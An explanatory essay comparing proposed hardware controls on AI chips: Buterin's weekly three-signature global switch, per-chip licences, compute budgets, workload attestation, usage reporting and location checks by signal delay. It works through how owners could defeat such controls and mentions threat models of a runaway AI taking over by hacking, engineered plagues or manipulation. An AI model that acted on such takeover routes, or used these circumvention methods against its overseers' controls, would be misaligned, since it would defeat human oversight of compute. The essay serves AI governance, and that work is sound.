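# Limiting AI chips: a global on-off switch compared with finer hardware controls

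## AI chips, licences and the three questions that separate the designs

Hardware controls on AI chips are features built into the processors that train and run AI models. They would let someone other than the owner limit or check what those processors do. The bluntest proposal is a global switch, which would let every equipped chip keep running only while a fixed group of international bodies kept signing one authorization for all of them. Finer designs would license chips one at a time, cap how many can work together, check what they compute, or report how much they compute. Nobody has built a global switch, and most of the finer designs are also proposals, though chips on the market already contain some of the parts.

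Chips are a practical target for regulation because, unlike data and algorithms, they can't be copied for almost nothing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that outsiders can detect large training runs by the power they draw, that sellers can withhold chips, and that anyone with the right meter can count the operations a chip performs. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule could cover them without affecting phones or laptops.

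### Chips, clusters and computation

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The usual example in this literature is Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chips are assembled. A chip sits on a circuit board with its memory, several boards share a server, racks of servers make up a cluster, and a data centre houses the clusters. The links that carry data between a cluster's chips are its interconnect, which must be fast for the chips to work together as one large computer.

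The number of chips that makes a cluster worth controlling is a policy choice. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets the threshold just above the capacity of 16 H100s. Frontier AI companies typically train on more than 100,000.

Training produces a model. Software runs a very large number of examples through the model and, when the output is wrong, adjusts the weights, the numbers that set how strongly the model's parts influence one another. In a big training run, thousands of chips share this work and must keep pooling their adjustments, so training depends heavily on the interconnect. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The weights stay fixed, and one copy of the model needs far fewer chips than the training run did.

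The same chips both train and run AI models, which complicates any control aimed only at training. This problem has grown recently. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, improvements increasingly come from further training after the main run and from extra computation during use.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 2.5 × 1.3. FLOP measure the size of a computing job, while FLOP per second measure the speed of a machine. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. The draft treaty would start monitoring at 10<sup>22</sup>.

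*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre with 8,000 racks can perform about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per second. At that rate, the site would pass the treaty's monitoring line in one second and the EU's threshold in about 17 minutes. Real training jobs run well below a site's peak speed, so they would take longer. A FLOP count also doesn't show what the computation was for, since a climate simulation and a weapons model can have the same total.

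### Signatures, firmware and attestation

Nearly every design here relies on digital signatures. A signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed that message, and the check fails if even one character has been changed.

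An iPhone, for example, won't install software without a valid signature, and Apple signs the apps it approves. The owner can do what they like with the case and the battery, but can't produce Apple's signature. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, uses the iPhone's app restrictions to argue that much of what on-chip governance needs is already in wide commercial use.

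An AI chip could use the same check for permission to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes that the manufacturer wire the authorizer's public key permanently into the circuit, so that an owner could not replace it with their own. An attacker who took the chip apart would find no useful secret, because a public key can only check signatures. The private key would stay with the authorizer, but anyone who stole it could issue unlimited permissions.

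A cheaper option is to put the check in firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's basic functions. Manufacturers can often update firmware after sale, so *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), an earlier proposal by Petrie, would use an update to add the check to chips already sold. The H100 already checks at start-up that its firmware carries a valid signature.

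In attestation, the chip signs and an outsider checks, whereas a licence is signed by an authority and checked by the chip. In the sequence O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip first creates its own pair of keys and shares the public one. A protected part of the chip then takes measurements, such as which firmware is loaded and how many operations have run, and the chip signs them with its private key. By verifying the signature, the outsider learns that the figures came from that chip and that nobody altered them on the way. The signature doesn't show that the measurements were accurate in the first place, and an attacker with physical access would target either the part that takes them or the private key.

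### Stopping a chip by letting permission lapse

Sending a "stop" message to a distant chip fails if the owner wants to keep it running, because the message has to arrive over a network that the owner controls. The owner can unplug the cable or put the machine in a shielded room. Petrie points out that there is no reliable way to get an "off" signal to chips in unknown locations.

Reversing the default solves this. If the chip needs a fresh message to keep running, an owner who cuts the cable only cuts off their own supply of permission. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down. Petrie's version would put thousands of small security circuits on each chip, and every one of them would go through the same cycle:

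1. The circuit generates a long random number, and the chip's owner passes it to the authorizer.
2. If the authorizer approves, it signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
3. The circuit checks the signature and the number, then adds a set amount to its stored allowance.
4. Each operation takes one off the allowance. At zero, the circuit blocks the part of the chip that it guards.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The random number prevents the owner from saving an old licence and using it twice. As a side effect, the licence works on only one circuit, because no other circuit holds that number. A global switch instead needs a device-independent signature that every equipped chip accepts.

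None of this requires a live connection. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, separates a slow online loop, where an authority signs licences, from a fast local loop, where the hardware meters use and enforces the cap. Someone could also deliver the licences on a storage device, as Petrie suggests for emergencies.

Accidents can also turn chips off. A long network failure would use up the allowances of chips whose owners had done nothing wrong, and if every copy of the signing key were destroyed, the chips would never run again. Petrie proposes keeping backup keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested weekly signatures for the global switch in *d/acc* (2025). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) mentions a firmware renewal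 every three months, with the option of a shorter interval. A chip with a week of permission left can run for another week after the authorities decide to stop it, but shorter intervals make it more likely that an outage will shut chips down.

Much of the current policy debate concerns a different kind of off-switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026) surveys the emergency shutdowns that US policymakers have recently proposed requiring. These range from blocking one network address to disconnecting a whole data centre. Each works only if whoever has technical control of the switch, often a company, carries out the order. Shutdown by lapse is for cases where that party refuses or can't be found.

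### Three questions

A chip can be made to stop when its permission to run lapses. Designers still have to decide whose chips stop, for what reason, and whether a given control needs to stop any chips at all.

One question is whether a control is targetable, meaning that it can single out a chip, an owner or a country. Per-chip licences are targetable because the authorizer can sign for one chip and not another. CNAS wants this for export controls, so that a smuggled chip would get no renewal. It would also let a government that held the key switch off a rival's chips and leave its own running. Buterin's all-or-nothing signature is meant to prevent this.

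One question is whether a design can distinguish between uses of a chip. A per-chip licence mostly can't. Petrie's 2024 proposal explicitly aims to enable or disable chips and leaves aside fine-grained control of their use. A regulator could ask an owner what a chip is for before signing its licence, but nothing in the chip would check the answer.

Caps on cluster size address use indirectly, because the largest training runs need many chips on fast links and smaller jobs don't. Workload attestation, which reports on the job a chip is running, is the only design that addresses use directly. However, *Resourced Authority* points out that hardware can attest only to quantities it can measure, such as FLOP or running time. People or software elsewhere have to judge whether a job did any harm.

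One question is whether a design blocks use or only reports it. Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and only enforcement constrains anyone directly. A report can still lead to a fine, an inspection or a diplomatic dispute, but the chip keeps running in the meantime. Blocking can also be partial. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulates circuits that slow a chip gradually, cutting performance by up to 80%.

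The main designs answer the three questions as follows.

| Design | Singles out a chip, owner or country? | Tells one use from another? | Blocks or reports? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global switch | No | No | Blocks | Proposal |
| Per-chip licence | Yes | No; it limits time or amount of computation | Blocks | Proposal for AI chips; other products have commercial versions |
| Cluster cap | At the point of sale if the group of chips is fixed; at any time if the cap is adjustable | Only by the size of the job | Blocks links beyond the cap | Proposal |
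| Workload attestation | Yes; each chip signs for itself | Yes, in principle | Reports | Some chips can attest to their firmware; detailed checks of large workloads are unsolved |
| Usage reporting | Yes | Roughly; it gives amounts and perhaps broad types of job | Reports | Cloud companies keep billing records; signed reports from the chip are a proposal |

The last two rows overlap. O'Gara and colleagues treat both as forms of one mechanism, which ranges from reporting signed totals of computation, to distinguishing AI jobs from other jobs, to verifying details such as which data went into a model. More detailed reports reveal more about a company's business to outsiders, so a plain total is more private as well as easier to produce.

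The entries in the "blocks or reports" column are the most likely in the table to change. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would seal a second processor in with each AI chip. Depending on its firmware, that processor could verify claims about the chip or enforce rules on it, so an update could turn a chip delivered as a reporting tool into a blocking tool. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Designers can also combine reporting and blocking on purpose. CNAS, for example, would let an authority withhold a licence from a user who refuses a legally required check.

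Controls can be granular in different ways, so "global" and "granular" don't describe two ends of a single scale. A per-chip licence can control exactly whose chips run, but it distinguishes between workloads hardly better than the global switch does. Workload attestation distinguishes between uses better than either, but it doesn't stop anything. An adjustable cluster cap can be targeted at particular owners, but a blacklisted owner can still run every chip separately. Someone who asks for "more granular" controls could want any of these, and they carry different risks.

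The two words also obscure the number of signers. A global switch has several signers by definition, but per-chip licences don't have to come from a single authority. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the licensing keys. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the power to set a chip's rules could sit with its owner, with a quorum of states, or somewhere in between. A per-chip licence that five governments must approve is harder for any one of them to abuse than a licence issued by a single ministry, even though the circuit on the chip could be almost identical.

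Granular hardware can also serve a global purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using per-chip licences as a pause button. In an emergency, the authority would stop renewing all licences, and the chips would stop when their licences expired, as they would under a global switch. But an authority with per-chip licences can also pause only the chips in a single warehouse, or exempt those it favours while calling the result a global pause. The signers of a device-independent authorization can only keep every equipped chip running or let them all stop.

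## The global switch: one set of signatures for every chip

Vitalik Buterin proposed this all-or-nothing authorization in January 2025 as a fallback in case milder rules proved too weak. Most of his essay *d/acc* is about speeding up technologies that defend people and spread power, such as vaccines, air monitoring and secure software. When he made that case a year earlier, people in AI safety objected that there might not be time. They argued that if AI reached human level in three years and far exceeded it three years later, governments would also have to slow down the dangerous technologies. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his position, and *d/acc* sets out the regulation he would support if AI risk were high and the dangerous systems were perhaps five years away.

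Buterin's first choice is legal liability, which would let people sue those who use, deploy or develop an AI system that causes damage. He also suggests making owners liable for any equipment that an AI hacks in the process of causing a catastrophe, which would push everyone to secure their computers. He contrasts liability, which doesn't depend on how engineers currently build AI, with SB-1047, a California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. By the time he wrote, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. But liability does little to restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt their armed forces from safety rules. He would turn to the switch only if he became convinced that liability wasn't enough.

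### What the switch would do

The goal is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Buterin thinks one year of working on the problem as if in wartime could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He mentions simpler groundwork for a pause, such as registering AI hardware and verifying its location, and describes the switch as a more advanced approach.

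Manufacturers would put a trusted chip, a small security processor, into new industrial-scale AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if this chip received three signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the three would have no military affiliation. Consumer hardware would be exempt. Buterin doesn't name the bodies or define what counts as industrial-scale.

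The signatures would be device-independent, so a set that kept one machine running would work on all the others too. A signature is only a number, so anyone with a copy can pass it on. If the signatures never became public, the three bodies could announce a pause and then secretly give a valid set to one favoured owner.

Buterin's optional extra would close this gap, though he doesn't say why he suggests it. The trusted chip could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers maintain together. This would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Any working signatures would then be public, so every owner could copy them. The chip would also need a way to tell the real blockchain from an imitation running on the owner's machines.

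The signers couldn't choose how much compute to cut. A missing signature stops all the hardware that carries the switch, so the reduction is at most that hardware's share of the world's compute. Buterin accepts a 90–99% reduction because a higher target would mean putting kill switches in laptops or forcing harsh measures on small countries.

Even 90% coverage would take years to reach, because the switch goes only into new hardware. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and every new industrial chip carried the switch, older chips would still make up 12.5% of the total after three years. Their share would fall below 10% during the fourth year and below 1% during the seventh. Retiring old chips would speed this up, while consumer hardware or unequipped new chips would slow it down. If dangerous systems were five years away, there would be little time to reach an agreement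 before installation had to begin.

### A normal week and a week without one signature

In a normal week, the scheme would work roughly like this:

1. Each of the three bodies signs the same short message, which permits all equipped hardware to run until midnight on a stated Sunday.
2. The bodies publish the message and their signatures.
3. Data-centre operators download them and pass copies to their servers.
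4. The trusted chip in each machine checks the signatures against three stored public keys, checks that the message is current, and lets the machine run until the stated time.

The chips don't have to send anything back to the signers, who don't need to know who owns the hardware, where it is or what it is computing.

Suppose one of the three bodies declines to sign. The other two publish their signatures as usual, and the equipped machines keep running until last week's permission expires at midnight on Sunday. Every trusted chip then has only two of the three valid signatures it needs, and the machines all stop together, whoever owns them and whatever they are doing, without anyone sending a stop command. Neither the other two bodies nor the owners can make up for the missing signature.

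The machines start again once all three bodies have signed a new message. The objecting body can hold a pause for a year just by withholding its signature, while keeping the machines running for that year takes 156 signatures, each of them on time. The trusted chip can't distinguish a deliberate refusal from a lost key or a burnt-down office, because in each case the signature is missing.

### The delay before the chips stop

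The chips can take up to seven days to stop after a decision to stop them. The delay is longest if a body decides just after signing, and only hours if it decides on Sunday evening. For a decision at a random moment, the average delay is three and a half days.

The wait could be longer in practice, because operators would want each new set of signatures before the old one ran out. If the bodies published a day early, the longest delay would be eight days. It would grow to almost 14 days if each chip counted seven days from when it received the signatures, because an owner could install each set at the last minute. A fixed expiry date prevents this, but only on hardware that can keep track of the date.

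In a week, a one-gigawatt data centre could perform about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at peak speed, roughly 600 times the EU's threshold, or 200 times the threshold at a third of that speed. A week's delay hardly matters for a pause of one or two years that begins on early warning signs. But Buterin also imagines the cut in compute deciding a "fast-paced battle" between people and a runaway AI, where a week could be far too long.

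### Telling new signatures from old ones

Signatures remain mathematically valid forever, so an owner could save one week's signatures and feed them to the hardware again after the bodies had stopped signing. To prevent this, the trusted chip needs a way to check that a signature is fresh. Buterin doesn't discuss this problem, so the options below are inferences from how signatures work.

A shared signature can't use the random number that keeps a per-chip licence fresh, because each chip produces a different number. The signing bodies could try collecting the numbers from all the chips and signing the whole list at once, but whoever compiled the list could leave a chip off, which would again make it possible to target individual chips. The same problem arises whenever freshness depends on a request from the chip, because someone can refuse the request.

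One alternative is a trusted clock, which the trusted chip would use to check an expiry date in the message. The owner then has a reason to attack the clock, since running it at half speed turns one week into two, and turning it back makes old signatures work again. The clock would therefore have to sit inside the sealed part of the hardware, with its own battery to keep time while the machine was off. An outside time signal doesn't solve the problem, because an owner can record it and replay it later, just like an old authorization. The chip could send a time service a random number to prove that the answer was new, but then the service could refuse to answer certain owners. Using many independent services would make a refusal less effective.

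The other alternative is a protected counter. The bodies number their messages, and the trusted chip permanently stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any message whose number isn't higher. Each message allows one week of running time, which the chip measures itself. An owner can't use a message twice but can save unused ones. If a machine sat in a warehouse for a year, its owner could save 52 messages and run it for a year after the bodies stopped signing.

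A combination would work better than either. The counter sets the earliest date the clock can show, because the true date can't be earlier than the date the bodies issued the latest accepted message. The meter on running time stops a busy machine after a week even if the owner has frozen its clock. The combination wouldn't cover stored machines whose clocks the owner has managed to stop. The blockchain proof wouldn't cover them either, because it shows that somebody once published a message but can't show a disconnected chip whether that message is still current.

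Device independence therefore has a technical drawback. An attacker gains a lot by corrupting a clock or counter, and the owner has physical access to the machine for years.

### Buterin's argument in five premises

Buterin gives several reasons why the switch would bring large benefits at little risk. As premises, they run as follows:

1. Available compute strongly affects how capable AI is, so cutting it by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether people can stop a runaway system.
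2. Until a pause happens, merely having the switch does developers little harm.
3. Because the control is in the hardware and the signatures work everywhere, it is hard to exempt particular users. A legal order to shut down could more easily acquire exceptions for militaries.
4. Inspectors can verify compliance by random checks.
5. Having to go online every week is annoying enough to create strong pressure against extending the scheme to consumer hardware.

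The design itself gives some grounds for judging the claims about standby costs and the weekly chore.

The weekly routine would place little burden on developers, since the message is tiny and the signers learn no trade secrets. The bigger problem is the risk of an accidental stop. A missed deadline would stop equipped hardware all over the world, whereas a missing per-chip licence stops only one chip. Suppose each body misses one deadline in a thousand, at random. With 156 signatures due in a year, the chance that at least one goes missing is 1 − 0.999<sup>156</sup>, or about 14%. To bring that below 1% a year, each body could miss no more than about one deadline in 16,000, or one in roughly 300 years.

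The bodies could do much better than this by aiming to publish several days early, which would give them time to fix a failure. But each day of margin adds a day to the longest delay in a real emergency.

The possibility of a deliberate pause would also affect developers before one happened. Anyone financing a data centre would have to consider that its chips might sit idle for two years, 40% of the working life of a chip that lasts five. A pause called on a false alarm would do serious harm by Buterin's own standards, since elsewhere in *d/acc* he calls the costs of delaying technology and growth hard to overstate. The premise is therefore right about routine operation but too optimistic about the effects of a possible pause, unless the three bodies prove exceptionally reliable.

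The claim about consumer devices is weaker, though it has some support. When Microsoft announced in 2013 that its Xbox One console would have to check in online every 24 hours, customers protested and the company dropped the plan within two weeks. People would be just as angry to come home from a two-week holiday to a laptop that had stopped working. But most consumer devices are online nearly all the time and already download updates without their owners noticing, so a weekly message of a few hundred characters could arrive the same way. A government that wanted to include laptops could also lengthen the interval to three months, which would remove most of the annoyance.

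The pressure to include consumer devices would also grow. Buterin expects that in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. If he is right, a switch that covers only industrial hardware will become less effective over time, and its supporters will have a safety argument for extending it. A legal limit on which hardware may carry the switch would protect consumers better than inconvenience would.

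### A stopgap that needs agreement

Buterin draws a different conclusion from the same forecast. He thinks liability and the switch both have holes and can only be stopgaps. Laptops would keep improving during a pause, and he wants to use that time to strengthen defences against the ways an AI might take over. People would need better cyber-defence in case it hacks computers, better protection against disease in case it creates a plague, and better tools for judging information in case it manipulates them. The value of the switch therefore depends on what defences people build during the pause.

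Getting the switch into the world's chips is a separate problem. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that a reader called the proposal naive. The reader argued that no one could pause 90–99% of the world's computing power for one to two years without military enforcement, which clearly wouldn't happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting and replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult to some extent.

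That reply is an admission of the difficulty, but it leaves out who would enforce the scheme. The objection is much stronger at the beginning than once the switch is in place, because stopping the chips then takes no force. At the beginning, governments have to agree to require the switch and to keep factories from making hardware without it. The 90% target allows for small holdouts, but the scheme would miss it if a single country with more than a tenth of the world's compute stayed out, even if everyone else complied.

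If people must accept limits, Buterin would rather limit everyone equally and do the hard work of getting them to cooperate than use coercion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to sign a limit on its AI hardware. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralized power.

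### Buterin on slowing AI in 2026

Buterin returned to the subject in November 2026. Early that month, Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* that Buterin backed slowing the race to build AI data centres. On 28 November, Buterin published *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, and said he had only medium confidence in his own views. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the idea that people who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign and explain their concerns to the media and governments.

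Alexander opposes SURA and wants to keep open another option, which he calls Plan C. Safety-minded companies would build the largest lead they could, then pause together when AI was about to become dangerous. They would use that lead to make one system safe and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports campaigning for a worldwide pause, under the name Plan A.

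Buterin thinks Plan C is in practice the same as openly nationalist racing, because both rest on the belief that the good side must build dangerous AI first. He criticizes it using Alexander's own older distinction between weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin considers Plan C the second kind, since several companies could each regard themselves as the careful one. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he warns that they might then treat each other's progress as a threat, and the plan would turn into a race. The pause in Plan C would depend on the leading companies trusting one another at that moment, whereas a global switch would stop every company, careful or not.

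The remedies that EconoTimes describes also divide control, but over models rather than chips. Buterin suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights across several jurisdictions so that no single organization could easily control all of them. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Neither article mentions the chip switch.

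The newer essay makes the timing of the switch look worse. Buterin describes one camp that expects AI powerful enough to destroy the world in perhaps less than three years. If capacity doubled annually, less than 90% of the world's compute would have the switch by then, even if an agreement took effect today. But the switch would fit with his sympathy for companies that publish their models' weights. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but running it for millions of users still takes industrial hardware, which the switch could turn off.

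## Licences for individual chips, compute budgets and usage reports

Per-chip licences are an off-switch like the global one, but the authority can renew one owner's licence and refuse another's. This takes more administration than a shared authorization, because the authority must keep a register of chips and owners and answer every application. For AI chips, such licences are still proposals. Usage reporting is further along, and the US Congress may soon require location checks on exported chips.

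### The licence, the meter and what happens at zero

The licence is a small signed file that sets an amount of use, an end date or both. The owner can save a licence that has no end date for later, while a licence that sets no amount lets the chip run at full speed until the licence expires. The licence in *Resourced Authority* sets a budget, a time window and the AI model that may use them.

A compute budget is an allowance measured in computation. To enforce any allowance, the chip needs a meter, which could count time, energy, operations or data moved. Time is the simplest to count because every chip has a clock, but an idle hour uses up as much of the allowance as a busy one. Energy use tracks the work done more closely. An H100 drawing its full 700 watts uses about 118 kilowatt-hours in a week, but a more efficient successor could do more computation with the same energy.

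Counting operations fits the FLOP thresholds in law, but the rules must define an operation, because an H100 can do about twice as many per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The amount of data moved between chips hints at the kind of job, since large training runs exchange a lot. But engineers could rewrite a training program to exchange less, so a low reading wouldn't rule out training.

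Designers also have to choose what the chip does when the allowance runs out. Petrie and colleagues consider several options for their guarantee processor, the sealed second processor that enforces rules on an AI chip. It could require a licence only for very large training runs, which developers would have to pass an audit to get, or it could require one for any use, perhaps with a basic set of safe actions that always work. They also mention that the processor could accept a licence from any one of several governments. A chip could then keep running with one government's approval, unlike under the global switch, where any signer can stop every chip by refusing to sign.

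### Offline Licensing and the firmware version

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, described Offline Licensing while looking for safeguards that might let the US government exempt some chips from its export restrictions. A chip's owner applies to a regulator, which can sign a licence for a set amount of computing on that chip. The owner loads the licence, and the chip meters its own work without a network connection. When the allowance runs out, the chip drops to about 1% of its normal speed until the owner loads another licence. At that speed, 10,000 smuggled chips would do the work of about 100.

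Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, reduced the idea to a minimal version that could run in firmware:

1. At start-up, or when the allowance runs out, the chip looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity number and the size of the allowance. The licence's serial number must also be higher than that of any licence the chip has used.
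3. It records the serial number, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally.
4. The meter counts down with every tick of the chip's clock. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, close to an H100's speed, the licence lasts a little under a week. He counts cycles because every AI chip can count them and regulators can easily write rules about running time. A chip could compare several clocks to detect tampering, and a mismatch would have to carry a penalty for the owner, such as losing the rest of the allowance.

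The permanent record of used licences limits how short the licences can be. The most secure place for it is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 and burned one for each licence, each licence would have to last at least 2.6 weeks on average over a five-year life of 260 weeks. Licences would have to last longer if the owner often switched the chip off, because the unused part of a licence is lost when the chip loses power. A shortage of fuses could therefore delay an emergency halt by weeks.

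An owner could also hoard unused licences and keep running the chip after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie proposes that the regulator sign more licences only after the chip attests that it has used its earlier ones.

Owners could apply for licences by email or through a website. Petrie doesn't want chip makers to decide on the applications, since they might approve too many to avoid the bad publicity of refusals. The makers could still deliver approved licences through their existing servers.

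### Embedded off-switches

Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single firmware check with thousands of security blocks, small circuits that each need a licence for their own random number. Each block would also do a minor job that the chip can't work without, such as adding numbers or sending a data packet left or right depending on the first digit of its address. A controller on the chip would collect the blocks' numbers for the owner to send off, then pass each returned licence to its block. If enough blocks ran out of allowance, the chip's results would become useless.

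The controller doesn't have to be secure, because each block rejects any licence that doesn't match its own number. Someone trying to unlock the chip would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

The blocks would take up little of the chip. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie uses this share as his estimate of the area. He leaves out the wiring to the blocks and assumes that engineers can pack the blocks' transistors as tightly as those in the rest of the chip.

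Petrie's calculations include a case with a million chips, 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block each day. The authorizer would then have to produce two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, so software would do the signing and officials would only set the rules.

Each chip would also have to send out data, which Petrie estimates at about 10 kilobytes. That is enough for roughly 600 random 128-bit numbers, but 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. Operators of data centres that are cut off from the internet might object to sending even small amounts of data, since an outsider can't tell random numbers from encrypted secrets.

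Petrie would mix several kinds of block on one chip, so that a single mathematical breakthrough couldn't unlock all of them. One variant uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authorizer a copy. For each licence, the block asks for 50 of the bits, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half of the bits. Petrie reasons that the eavesdropper would then have to guess about 25 unknown bits, which would take around a year at one guess per second.

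This estimate is too optimistic, because some requests cover mostly bits that the attacker already knows. The attacker knows half of the bits and has an even chance of guessing each of the others, so they get each requested bit right with a probability of three quarters. If the block requests a new set of bits after every failure, each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.75<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At one attempt per second, the attacker would succeed in about three weeks on average. More secret bits or a longer delay would fix the problem.

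### What a regulator could learn from issuing licences

Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. A week has 604,800 seconds, so the chip does about 2.42 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per week. For a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the developer needs:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (2.42 × 10<sup>20</sup>) ≈ 413,000 chip-weeks of licences

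A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 410,000 chip-weeks, which could be 100,000 chips for about four weeks or 8,000 chips for a year. The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP corresponds to about 41,000 chip-weeks, and the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to about 41. If unlicensed chips ran at 1% of their full speed, 100,000 of them would take about eight years to complete the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run.

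A regulator can use licence totals to work out the most computing a company could have done on its licensed chips. For example, a company with licences for 50,000 H100-weeks can't have done a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run on those chips, because even at their peak 8-bit speed they could perform only about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The regulator would also see who was applying for more capacity, and could stop renewing licences for chips that an inspector failed to find.

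A high total is much harder to interpret. With 413,000 chip-weeks, a company could do one training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a thousand runs of 10<sup>23</sup>, or no training at all, using the chips only to answer customers' questions. If the licences count time, the chips might have sat idle. The regulator also can't tell whether the chips worked together or who was renting them.

A low total can also hide a large training run. One company could train a model for two weeks on 100,000 chips, then pass the weights to a partner to train for another two. Each would need only about half the licences, and neither would appear to have done a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

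Compute budgets have a similar limitation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that if each chip has a finite budget, training above a certain scale will require a renewed licence. This holds only if the regulator also knows how many chips an owner can combine. If each chip started with 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, 100,000 of them could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run without any renewals.

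### Reporting thresholds and cloud records

Companies can report the same quantities without any lock on the chip. Under the EU AI Act, a company whose model passes the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. The revoked US order covered hardware as well, requiring owners to report clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s.

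A developer's own count needs checking, and some of the evidence is in cloud providers' bills, which record how many chips each customer rented and for how long. If a developer reported a run of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after renting 200,000 chip-weeks, enough for nearly ten times that much computation, a regulator would have reason to ask about the rest. But a developer that owns its data centres has no such bills, and a customer can divide its work among several providers.

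Export controls are making these records more important. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under it, overseas data centres need a US licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If these are the points that US export rules already use to rate chips, the limit is around 760 H100s, at about 15,800 points each. That many H100s would take about a year to do 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the rule applies to customers far smaller than the leading AI companies. This licence is a legal document that the chips don't check.

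To comply, a data centre must know who its customers are. Faisal also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia now asks neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips and rent them out, for their customer lists before allocating chips to them. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is accurate, Nvidia is collecting some of the information a licensing authority would want.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

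A location check works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and replies, and the server times the round trip. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

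The owner can delay the chip's reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because network congestion can also cause delays.

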